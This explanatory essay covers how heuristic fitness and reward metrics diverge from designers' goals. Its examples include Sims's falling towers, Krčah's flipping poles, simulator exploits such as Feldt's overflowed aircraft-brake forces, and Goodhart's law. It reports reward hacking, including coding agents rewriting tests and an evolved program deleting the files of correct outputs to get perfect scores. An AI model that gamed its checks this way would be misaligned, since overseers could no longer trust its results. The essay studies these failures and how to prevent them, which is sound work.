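# How heuristic metrics come apart from the goals they stand for in optimisation

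## The intended problem and the measured problem

Optimisation is the search for the best candidate in a set, such as the gait that moves a legged robot fastest or the program that passes the most tests. To run the search, a computer needs a number to maximise. For many tasks, nobody knows how to define a number that captures what they want, so designers use a heuristic metric, a simpler number that usually correlates with the goal, such as how far the robot travels. Researchers call this metric a fitness function when they breed programs by simulated evolution and a reward function when they train agents by trial and error.

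The candidate with the highest score can be useless, or worse than useless, by the designer's own standards. A loophole is a way to score high without doing the job, and when an optimiser finds and uses one, machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking. In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed, and some of them fell over instead of walking. Today's coding agents also hack their rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests among the current forms.

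### Tasks with no formula for success

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) contrasts most industrial robots, which perform precisely defined tasks, with autonomous robots, which have to cope with surroundings their designers did not lay out. Engineers can usually describe an industrial robot, and often its task, with equations of motion, so finding a good controller is mostly a mathematical problem. The designers of an autonomous robot can say what they want at a high level ("find the objects and bring them back"), but no tractable set of equations covers the robot, its surroundings and everything that might happen there.

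Often the high-level statement is incomplete as well. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) describes some real-world problems as "so ill-defined that we do not know exactly what we should optimize for". Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, traces this to the common sense, moral intuitions and cultural norms that people leave unsaid when they make a request. Nobody has a procedure for turning all of these into a fitness function. For example, a robot told to cross an office can break an expensive vase on the way and still reach its destination, and adding a penalty for broken vases would address only that kind of damage.

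Optimising for success directly can also be impractical, even when success is easy to recognise. If a robot must find objects and carry them to a nest, counting the objects at the nest after each trial would measure exactly what the designer wants. But robots with random controllers will almost never deliver anything, so they all score zero and the search has no basis for choosing between them. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. They usually address it by giving partial credit for things that ought to lead to success, and each such term builds in an assumption about how the task gets done. A designer who rewards the robot for getting closer to a light, for example, assumes that closer is better, but the robot may first have to back away if there is a dead end between it and the light.

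Speed and distance are cheap to record, and they give even hopeless beginners different scores, which probably explains much of their popularity. Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much prior knowledge of the solution each one contains. Those with the least can be very short. Several groups that evolved walking robots used the distance travelled, $F = d$, and nothing else. Others used the height of a winged robot, the speed of a small blimp, or how far a robot dog had pushed a ball. A 1996 experiment by Floreano and Mondada sits nearer the other end of the scale. They wanted a small wheeled robot to drive around a maze without hitting the walls, and scored it at each moment by

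$$f = \operatorname{mean}(v_l, v_r)\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{|v_l - v_r|}\bigr)\,(1 - s),$$

where $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the left and right wheels and $s$ is the strongest reading from the infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. The factors reward fast wheels, straight driving and open space. Nothing in the formula refers to getting around the maze, yet after 50 generations the best controller could do so indefinitely without a collision.

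A crude metric can work well, and most of the experiments in the survey ended with a robot that did its task. That record somewhat overstates how well the metrics work because, as the survey points out, researchers whose robots failed mostly did not publish. Roboticists still use such metrics. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports that success rate is the most common metric in robot learning and that distance from the goal is common in pick-and-place tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) computes "progress" as an object's initial distance from its goal minus its final distance, though it uses this to diagnose how robots behave, not to train them.

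### Two methods of search

An evolutionary algorithm imitates selective breeding. It starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and scores each with the fitness function. It then produces offspring by copying the best scorers with small random changes or by combining parts of two of them. It scores the offspring and repeats the cycle for many generations. In evolutionary robotics, a candidate is usually a controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and sometimes includes the robot's body as well. The experiments that Nelson and colleagues survey typically had populations of 20 to 100 and needed 20 to 300 generations, or 400 to 30,000 scored candidates per run. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) put it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the designer hopes that the offspring of the robots that walked farthest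 will walk even farther.

Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The candidate here is the policy $\pi$, the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Bigr],$$

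where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Actions that tend to lead to high reward become more probable. An evolutionary algorithm usually works from one total score per trial, while reinforcement learning can also use the rewards along the way. Under both methods the designer's real aim affects the outcome only so far as the metric and the test conditions reflect it. How hard a search pushes on the metric is its optimisation pressure, which one can measure by the number of candidates tried, the number of training steps or the distance from the starting policy.

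### The two problems in symbols

Let $X$ be the set of candidates the designer would be willing to use, and let $V(x)$ be the intended value of candidate $x$: how good it is by the designer's real aim, in the real setting. Let $\hat X$ be the set from which the optimiser may actually choose, and $M(x)$ the score that $x$ receives in the test setting. The intended problem is to find

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in X} V(x),$$

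and the measured problem is to find

$$\hat x \in \arg\max_{x \in \hat X} M(x).$$

Nobody has written down in full what $V$ stands for. People can often judge it for one candidate at a time by watching the robot, and they found most of the known failures this way.

Two quantities describe the damage. The gap is what the designer misses by solving the measured problem, and the baseline loss is how far the selected candidate falls below an ordinary starting candidate $x_0$, such as the robot the designer had before the search began:

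$$\text{gap} = V(x^*) - V(\hat x), \qquad \text{baseline loss} = V(x_0) - V(\hat x).$$

Since $x^*$ is at least as good as $x_0$, the gap is never smaller than the baseline loss. It can be much larger, and a search that leaves a large gap may still have been worth running. If the starting robot delivers 10 parcels, the selected one 60 and the best possible one 100, the gap is 40 and the baseline loss is −50, which is a gain. A positive baseline loss is worse than a gap alone, because the designer would have done better not to optimise. Skalse and co-workers, as reported by Wang and colleagues, reserve the term reward hacking for roughly this case, where optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward.

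A reversal is a pair of candidates $x$ and $y$ with $M(x) > M(y)$ but $V(x) < V(y)$. If the two problems share one set of candidates, a positive gap requires a reversal or a tie in $M$, because a positive gap means $V(x^*) > V(\hat x)$, while $M(\hat x) \ge M(x^*)$ since $\hat x$ maximises $M$. A reversal does not imply a positive gap, because a metric can put any number of mediocre candidates in the wrong order and still rank $x^*$ first.

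Wang and colleagues likewise define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. Their "proxy gap" is the true value of a single output minus its proxy score, which is different from the gap above. Adding 100 to every proxy score lowers it by 100 for every output but doesn't change which output is selected.

### Where the two problems differ

The notation allows the intended and measured problems to differ in four places. One is the scoring formula. A cleaning robot that gets a point for each mess it removes can score higher by making new messes to remove, an example Lehman takes from earlier work on AI safety. Better sensors would not help, because the formula rewards the wrong thing.

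The measured problem also depends on the evaluation domain, the setting in which candidates are scored, including the simulator, the starting conditions and the test inputs. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which simulated animals had to learn which items were food and which were poison. The test happened to present food and poison in strict alternation, and evolution produced neural networks that scored very well by switching between eating and not eating, without learning to tell food from poison.

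The set of allowed candidates can also be too wide. In an example from the same collection, an evolutionary search for a lens system returned a design that met every formal specification but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

The last component is the instrument or code that does the scoring. It is strictly part of the evaluation domain, but is listed separately because a candidate can sometimes tamper with it. One evolved program deleted the files that held the correct outputs, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

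These categories overlap. Either a limit on thickness or a penalty for glass in the scoring formula would have ruled out the giant lens. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a repair, because changing the formula won't correct a faulty simulator.

### Six delivery robots

A metric can look excellent and still select the worst candidate. In an invented example, a designer wants robots that deliver parcels but scores them by metres driven, because the wheel sensors already record that.

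| Robot | Metres driven ($M$) | Parcels delivered ($V$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 5 |
| F | 80 | 0 |

Robot F drives in circles. Over A to E the correlation between metres and parcels is 1.0, the highest possible value: every extra 10 metres comes with one extra parcel. Over all six robots the means are 38.3 metres and 2.5 parcels, and the correlation is

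$$r = \frac{\sum (M - \bar M)(V - \bar V)}{\sqrt{\sum (M - \bar M)^2 \,\sum (V - \bar V)^2}} = \frac{-25}{\sqrt{3083.3 \times 17.5}} \approx -0.11.$$

Maximising distance selects F. The gap between F and E, the best available robot, is five parcels. If the designer started with C, the baseline loss is three parcels. Distance ranks ten of the fifteen pairs of robots correctly and reverses the other five, all of which include F.

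Checking a larger sample would not have made the designer safe, because a correlation averages over the whole sample, while the maximum can depend on one candidate. Suppose the designer tests 100 robots of each of the types A to E, and then a single F. The correlation over all 501 robots is about 0.97, which most people would call excellent, compared with the low correlation over the original six. Maximising distance still selects F, and the gap is still five parcels.

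It matters too where the sample came from. Robots A to E are the reference distribution, the ordinary candidates on which the metric was seen to track the intended value. Their correlation describes candidates that someone has already looked at, while an optimiser goes looking for the others, and it favours those with unusually high scores. (Any formal definition of a correlated proxy therefore has to state over which behaviour the correlation holds.)

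Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish this failure, which they call extremal Goodhart, from a milder one, regressional Goodhart. They consider a regulator who cannot observe the goal $G$ and so accepts every state whose metric $M$ reaches some threshold $c$. In regressional Goodhart, $M$ is $G$ plus random noise. A high threshold selects partly for lucky noise, so the accepted states have a predictably lower $G$ than $M$, though their $G$ is still higher than it would have been without selection. In extremal Goodhart, which includes the case of Robot F, states with extreme scores differ from the ordinary states in which people observed the relationship between $M$ and $G$, so that relationship may not hold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets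 stronger.

Scoring net displacement, the straight-line distance from start to finish, would give circling almost no reward. Roboticists have used both measures. One robot in the survey by Nelson and colleagues had to travel around a closed circuit, and its designers measured the full length of its path because a completed lap has no net displacement. Another group used a weighted sum of net displacement, greatest distance reached and path length, with a penalty for getting stuck. Other designers let each simulated robot settle before they began to measure, to avoid selecting robots that moved only by falling. For the delivery robots, net displacement would remove F, but a robot that delivers five parcels and returns to the depot would score zero, and one that drives 80 metres in a straight line past every address would score highest.

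### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists had met the same problem in human institutions. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had the most stable past relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to use it for control. In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the phrase a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation. Marilyn Strathern provided the popular wording, "When a measure becomes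 a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald T. Campbell, arguably came first. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the social processes it was meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, teaching contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test.

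Both laws came from settings where people have motives, such as banks and contractors that learn what the target is and change what they do. Robot F and the evolved programs to which Lehman and colleagues apply the laws have no motives, but trying many candidates and keeping the high scorers is enough to produce the same problem. The laws also give no estimate of how large the loss will be. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), attempts to formalise Goodhart's remark mathematically are only a few years old, and in some of them, whether the law holds depends on how common extreme errors in the metric are compared with extreme values of the goal.

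## Evolved walkers and jumpers that fall over

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at Thinking Machines Corporation, wanted animated creatures that nobody had to design by hand. In 1994 he published a system that evolved their bodies and controllers together. Each body was made of jointed rectangular blocks. Its genetic description was a graph in which each node specified a block's size, the type of joint and the connections to further blocks. A node could connect to itself, so one description of a leg segment could produce a chain of segments.

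The controller was a network of simple units spread through the body. Sensors measured joint angles and contact with the ground, the units computed functions such as sums, thresholds and oscillating waves, and the outputs acted as muscle forces at the joints. Sims typically kept a population of 300, and the best fifth survived each generation. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer.

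For movement on land, Sims scored each creature by its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motions that would push the creature along. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first runs instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them farther.

### How fast a falling tower travels

Suppose that a uniform tower of height $h$ metres tips over with its foot fixed in place. Its centre moves $h/2$ sideways, so over ten seconds its average speed is

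$$\bar v = \frac{h/2}{10} = \frac{h}{20}\ \text{m/s}.$$

A 20 m tower scores the same as a creature that walks at 1 m/s for the whole trial, and a 40 m tower scores twice as much. Nothing in the metric limits $h$. Sims restricted the candidates by discarding creatures with too many blocks and keeping block sizes within bounds, but did not change the formula.

The formula probably also explains why the towers appeared so readily. A mutation that makes the tower one metre taller adds 0.05 m/s even without a controller, while a new leg adds little until a controller moves it at the right time.

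The length of the trial does put a loose limit on the height, because tall towers fall slowly. The angle $\theta$ between the tower and the vertical obeys

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2h}\sin\theta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so from a given starting lean the time to fall grows with $\sqrt h$. If it starts with a lean of one degree, a 20 m tower lands after about six seconds, and a 53 m tower needs the full ten. The taller one still averages about 2.7 m/s, and with a larger lean it could be taller again.

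A longer trial would have favoured walkers, since a walker keeps going and a tower falls only once. Over 100 seconds, the 20 m tower averages 0.1 m/s, while the walker still averages 1 m/s. But each test would have taken ten times as long, when the tests already took up most of the computing time, and a 200 m tower would still have matched the walker. Giving more weight to speed late in the trial, as Sims did for his swimmers, has a similar effect and takes less computing time.

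A speed score also doesn't measure how much of the speed comes from the body and how much from the controller. This is still a problem for people who design the two together. *Beyond Task Reward* (2026) compares two simulated walkers that have almost the same task reward, 10.58 and 10.60, but depend on their controllers to very different degrees. Sims's tower is the extreme case because, if it starts with a slight lean, it scores the same with the controller switched off.

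### Settling before scoring

Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum height. Unstable towers therefore collapsed before scoring began. Without friction, the ground cannot push a body sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down and the creature gains no forward speed from the collapse.

With this patch, the land runs produced creatures that moved under their own power. Many were simple and shuffled or hobbled, and some rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air. Others moved like inchworms, crawled on legs or hopped.

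In principle, settling leaves part of the loophole open. A tower with a flat base already rests at a stable minimum and would stay up. If it is 20 m tall and 1 m wide, tipping it over requires raising its centre by only

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{20^2 + 1^2} - 10 \approx 0.012\ \text{m},$$

after which the centre falls about 9.5 m. A twitch of a joint near the base might be enough. Sims reported no such creatures among his walkers, but he took an extra precaution in a companion experiment, in which pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube and a tall one could simply fall onto it. There he let the bodies settle and also placed each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start farther back.

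Many current designers end the trial when the robot falls. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), a study of body and controller design, ends its crawling task if the height of the robot's root body leaves the range from 0 to 2.0 or its tilt exceeds 60 degrees. The tilt limit alone would do little against Sims's towers, because a falling tower has already covered 87% of its sideways distance when it reaches 60 degrees ($\sin 60^\circ \approx 0.87$). The height limit and the loss of further reward once the trial ends probably do more to prevent this strategy.

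Ending the trial early also helps humanoids that are learning to walk properly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a humanoid might walk perfectly for ten seconds, then fall and thrash on the ground, accumulating penalties for wasted energy. If the trial stops at the fall, the algorithm can reinforce the ten good seconds. The same work describes a 2024 experiment by Batra and colleagues without the height limit. Their simulated humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, while its feet hardly touched the ground. This is a loophole only if the designer wanted the humanoid to walk rather than just move.

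### Krčah's jumpers

Building on Sims's work, Peter Krčah used a different simulator to try to evolve creatures that would jump as high as possible. He measured jump height in two ways, and each failed differently.

His original metric was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall, static tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. If a jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it scores 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm, so any uniform tower taller than 29 cm scores higher without moving.

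Krčah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A tower that stood still now scored nothing, because its lowest block never rose. The new runs produced some extremely tall creatures with scores nearly ten times better, which looked like a great success until Krčah watched them. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, which was the block that had started lowest, swung up into the air as the creature turned over.

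The table compares the two metrics, in centimetres, on three creatures. The jumper's dimensions come from Krčah's experiment, and those of the other two are invented round numbers.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Height jumped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumper, 15 tall | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Static tower, 100 tall | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 tall, that flips | nearly 70 | about 70 | 0 |

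The pole scores well under both metrics, but the patch changed what it is rewarded for, from standing tall to flipping over. Under the original metric, it scores well because it is tall and top-heavy, and turning over adds nothing because that only lowers its centre of gravity. Under the patched metric, a pole that stays upright gains nothing from its height, while one that ends upside down gains roughly its own length.

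Sims had used a slightly different formula for his own jumpers in 1994. He measured the maximum height of the creature's lowest part, whichever part that happened to be at the time. If $z_i(t)$ is the height of block $i$ at time $t$, and block $b$ is the one that starts lowest, the two formulas are

$$M_{\text{Krčah}} = \max_t z_b(t), \qquad M_{\text{Sims}} = \max_t \min_i z_i(t).$$

The lowest block is never higher than block $b$, so Sims's score can't exceed Krčah's. Under Sims's score, a pole that stands on its head gets zero, because the head is the lowest part. The pole can earn points only while its whole body is off the ground.

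Sims got some simple jumping creatures this way, though they were less varied than his swimmers and walkers. His formula may also have a loophole. A tall, top-heavy creature with light legs could whip its legs upwards and be off the ground for a moment while its top was already falling. An athlete who tucks in the knees over a hurdle does something similar, so it isn't obvious whether a designer should object.

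### A walking task with an adjustable reward for falling

Krčah's two metrics differ only in which point of the body they track. In a student course paper, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, Riley (2015) varied that point in an experiment. The simulated two-legged robot is 200 pixels tall and starts in the middle of a world 1,400 pixels wide. Its score is the sideways distance from the centre to a measuring point on its body, divided by the maximum of 700. If the robot spreads its legs too far, it falls, the trial ends, and the measuring point swings down 89 degrees in the direction of travel.

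If the measuring point is at a fraction $p$ of the robot's height, a fall therefore adds about $200p/700 \approx 0.29p$ to the score. This is 0 for a point at the feet and 0.29 for a point at the top of the head. Walking to the edge of the world scores 1. Falling is a local optimum because small changes to a controller that falls forward tend to lower its score, even though a very different controller would score much higher.

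Riley evolved neural-network controllers for 15 generations, with ten runs at each of seven heights.

| Height of measuring point | Average best score | Added by a fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.727 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.716 | 0.07 |
| 33% | 0.562 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.605 | 0.14 |
| 67% | 0.601 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.706 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.581 | 0.29 |

The two lowest positions gave the best scores, as Riley had predicted, but scores did not decline steadily at higher positions, and the result at 75% was nearly as good. The bonus for falling makes these scores hard to compare, because a robot that scores 0.706 with the point at 75% may have walked only 0.49 of the way and covered the rest by falling. Riley also reports that every run produced some robots with perfect scores, which is hard to reconcile with average best scores between 0.56 and 0.73. Novelty search, a method that ignores the objective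 and rewards any new behaviour, reached only 0.191, though with a population of 10 instead of 100. Krčah (2016), in *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots*, found that novelty search does avoid getting stuck at local optima on certain problems.

The simulator has no real gravity and the robot's legs never leave the ground, so the experiment is weak evidence about walking robots. The arithmetic is more useful because it shows how a fixed height limits the reward for falling. For Riley's robot the limit is 0.29, well below the reward for walking the whole way. Sims's creatures had no such limit, because the search could change their height as well as their movements.

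### A reward for keeping the head up

In the 1990s Jeffrey Ventrella evolved jointed animated figures and ran into a milder form of the problem. When he rewarded only locomotion, some populations swung their heads wildly to shift their weight, and some used the head as a foot. He wanted more realistic movement, so he added terms for the head. The score had roughly the form

$$F = w_D D + w_H H - w_P P - w_C C,$$

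where $D$ measures locomotion, $H$ is the average height of the head, $P$ is the length of the path that the head traces and $C$ is the force with which it hits the ground. The weights $w$ set how much each term counts.

The reward for head height led to more upright figures, some of them vaguely human, with a large tail like a kangaroo's. The figures had no sensors and so couldn't correct their balance, which made sustained walking on two legs nearly impossible. The tail served as a third support. Another population evolved into something like a six-legged horse that walked sideways. Ventrella's formula had no term for the number of legs or the direction a figure faced as it walked. These results are still much better than a falling tower, since the figures moved and held their heads up.

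Choosing the weights took several attempts. When Ventrella set the penalty for head movement too high, the population converged on standing still. A figure that travels a distance $D$ moves its head about as far or farther, so $P$ is at least about $D$. If $D$ and $P$ have the same units, these two terms add at most $(w_D - w_P)D$ to a walker's score, which is negative once $w_P$ exceeds $w_D$. If the head bobs so much that its path is twice the distance travelled, standing still scores higher once $w_P$ exceeds half of $w_D$. A designer who doesn't yet know how the figures will move can't calculate the threshold exactly and has to find it by trial.

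### Could the designers have foreseen it?

Most of these results look predictable once they are known. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened, and ask them to give the experimenters some leeway. They also argue that experimenters are good judges of their own surprise. That is reasonable, but a surprised designer may still have overlooked something easy to check.

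Some of these failures were easy to check for. Krčah's static tower scores zero under the formula that Sims had published more than a decade earlier. Before starting a run, a designer can also calculate the scores of a few deliberately bad candidates, such as a statue and a falling pole, which would have exposed the flaws in Sims's speed metric and Krčah's original one. The flipping pole is harder to anticipate. Its score is easy to calculate once someone has thought of a creature that turns upside down to jump, but a designer can check by hand only the candidates they think of, and an evolutionary run scores thousands.

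Watching the highest-scoring creatures is more reliable than trying to predict what will evolve. Krčah's scores alone suggested a tenfold improvement, but looking at the creatures was enough to correct that impression. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to view their simulated solutions regularly and to look for ways that seemingly harmless design decisions could be exploited. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what will evolve, but even they sometimes get comical results from the first runs of a new experiment.

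The anecdotes can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits", which they published as 32 anecdotes. The stories are good evidence that such surprises occur, because they come first-hand from the researchers involved. But people submitted them because they were surprising, the organisers then picked the best, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Not all 32 are failures of a metric, since the collection also includes software bugs, solutions that were better than anyone had expected and parallels with biology.

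Researchers also seldom publish their failures, which creates a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their cases that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but the collection doesn't show how often it happens. They propose surveying researchers about how often they experience such surprises, though this would still depend on the researchers' own reports.

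## Designs that exploit the simulator

Sims's towers and Krčah's poles scored well because of flaws in a scoring formula. A sound formula can also select a useless candidate if the simulator gives it wrong numbers. Researchers often evolve robots and controllers in simulation first because it usually runs much faster than real time. No simulator copies physics exactly, and a search for high scores favours candidates whose scores are inflated by the simulator's errors.

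### An aircraft brake with a perfect score

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a computer engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, set out to evolve software that stops landing aircraft. An arriving plane hooks a cable attached to tape on two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) lists the software's requirements. The plane must stop within 335 metres, as close as possible to a target distance. The cable force may not exceed 360 kN, the pilot may not experience more than 2.8 g, and the pull on the hook may not exceed what the airframe can bear. Violations add penalty points, so a perfect program scores zero.

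The planes weigh 4 to 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 m/s, with a kinetic energy of up to 88.1 MJ. To absorb that much energy over 335 metres, the brakes must apply an average force of

$$\frac{88.1\ \text{MJ}}{335\ \text{m}} \approx 263\ \text{kN}.$$

On a 4-tonne plane, the same force would cause a deceleration of about 6.7 g. The program has no direct reading of the plane's mass. Every 10 metres, it receives the length of cable run out and the speed of the drum, then chooses the pressure for the next 10 metres.

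Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but almost at once it produced nearly perfect programs that seemed to handle even heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Feldt, the fault lay in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable:

1. The program demands an enormous braking pressure.
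2. The simulator works out the resulting force, which is too large for the computer to store.
3. The digits that don't fit are lost, and the number rolls over to zero, like a car's odometer after its highest reading.
4. A force of zero puts no stress on the cable, the hook or the pilot, so the program gets no penalty for any of them.

Suppose, for example, that the simulator stored the force in newtons as an unsigned 32-bit integer. The largest force it could store would be 4,294,967,295 newtons. A force one newton larger, about 12,000 times the cable's limit, would be stored as 0.

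*Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002), an earlier account, gave a different mechanism, in which the programs output NotANumber, the marker for an undefined result, at a crucial step. This fits the published system better, because its programs used Java floating-point numbers, which become infinite on overflow instead of rolling over to zero. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying infinity by zero, gives NotANumber. Testing whether NotANumber is greater than a limit always returns false, so a scoring routine that penalises only forces above 360 kN would add no penalty.

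NotANumber would also explain why the planes got no penalty for overrunning. A plane that meets no braking force doesn't slow down, so it should have passed the 335-metre mark. But if its position had become NotANumber, the test for overrunning would have come out false as well. The two accounts may describe the same fault, since Java converts NotANumber to the integer 0, but that is a guess.

Either way, these programs scored excellently but did terribly at the intended goal, since a real force of that size would have wrecked the plane or the cable. The scoring formula was fine, because it would have penalised them heavily if it had been given the true force.

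Feldt fixed the fault, reviewed the simulator again and restarted the experiment. He then ran the system 80 times, evolving 1,000 programs for 200 generations each time, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. Even the best of these failed 392 landings, the worst failed 3,609 and the average was 1,299. The task was therefore about as hard as he had thought, and the sudden early success had been a warning sign.

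Feldt wanted many different programs for one task so that a majority vote could outweigh the mistakes of any one of them. Among his ten best programs, 41 of the 120 possible teams of three failed less often than their best member. But a vote can't correct a mistake that all the programs share, and they had all evolved in the same simulator. Feldt calls the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" for this reason.

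### Free energy for swimmers and soft robots

Sims encountered a similar problem in 1994 with swimming creatures. His simulator first used the Euler method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but the errors could add up when motion was faster. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

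A weight on a frictionless spring shows how such a simulator can create energy. Let $x$ be the displacement of the weight, $v$ its speed, $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second and $h$ the time step. The Euler method computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and a real frictionless spring would keep it constant. Substituting the two equations gives

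$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n,$$

so the simulated spring gains energy at every step. With a time step of one millisecond, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% per second. One that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 50 every second. In water, drag would absorb the small gain but perhaps not the large one. Light parts can swing faster than heavy ones, which probably explains why the swimmers twitched their small parts.

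Sims's jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures found ways to move that obeyed physics. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims kept some of the cheats as "bloopers" at the end of a video. He had warned in 1994 that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures" (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming). "Inevitably" is a little strong, because selection can favour a bug only if a creature happens to trigger it and scores higher as a result.

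Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved robots built from soft cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting its time step to the robot. It treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Within one long time step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected any contact. The physics engine then pushed the cells back up, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

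The size of the push depends strongly on the time step. Suppose the engine treats the ground as a stiff spring with stiffness $k$. A cell of mass $m$ that arrives at speed $v$ can sink by up to $vh$ before the spring acts on it. The spring then holds an energy of up to

$$\tfrac12 k (vh)^2 = \frac{k h^2}{m} \cdot \tfrac12 m v^2,$$

although the cell has not slowed down to supply it. Doubling the time step quadruples this free energy. For a spring, $k/m = \omega^2$, so the factor is the same $h^2\omega^2$ as before.

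Unusually, each candidate's body in this case determined how accurately the simulator scored it. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the rule for the time step. The size limit only excludes robots known to cause errors, while the new time-step rule makes the simulator itself more accurate. Commercial software can have such faults too. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a review of attempts to repeat Sims's work on ordinary PCs, aims to highlight deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines.

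An easy check is to rerun the winning design with half the time step. A gait that depends on real physics should hardly change, while one that exploits integration errors should slow down. This check might not catch a fault like Sims's collision bug, which need not depend on the time step.

Watching the winning design, as Krčah did, catches more exploits. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student who was evolving soft robots in simulation. As a first exercise, the student ran a standard genetic algorithm and sent the supervisor a graph of the best fitness in each generation. The best fitness rose from a low value and levelled off, as it would in a healthy run. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away because of a bug in the physics simulation.

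The supervisor adds that people can usually spot such cases easily in virtual robots by looking at them, but that the same thing could happen in more opaque problems where visual inspection isn't possible.

Testing designs in the real world removes the simulator's errors, but the designs can still depend on the conditions of the test. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Feldt recounts that Thompson and Paul Layzell later varied the conditions during evolution and produced designs that tolerated changes in temperature.

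### Constraints that nobody wrote down

A search can produce an absurd design even when the simulator works correctly. A search by Christian Gagné and colleagues produced a lens system with a lens more than 20 metres thick. According to Lehman and colleagues, it beat two families of designs that an earlier study had identified as likely to be optimal by a factor of two. The optical calculation may well have been correct.

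The missing limit on thickness makes the factor of two hard to interpret. It let the optimiser choose from a set $\hat X$ that contains every acceptable design in $X$ and others besides, so

$$\max_{x \in \hat X} M(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in X} M(x).$$

Leaving out a constraint can never lower the best attainable score and often raises it. Some or all of the improvement could have come from glass no one would be willing to use.

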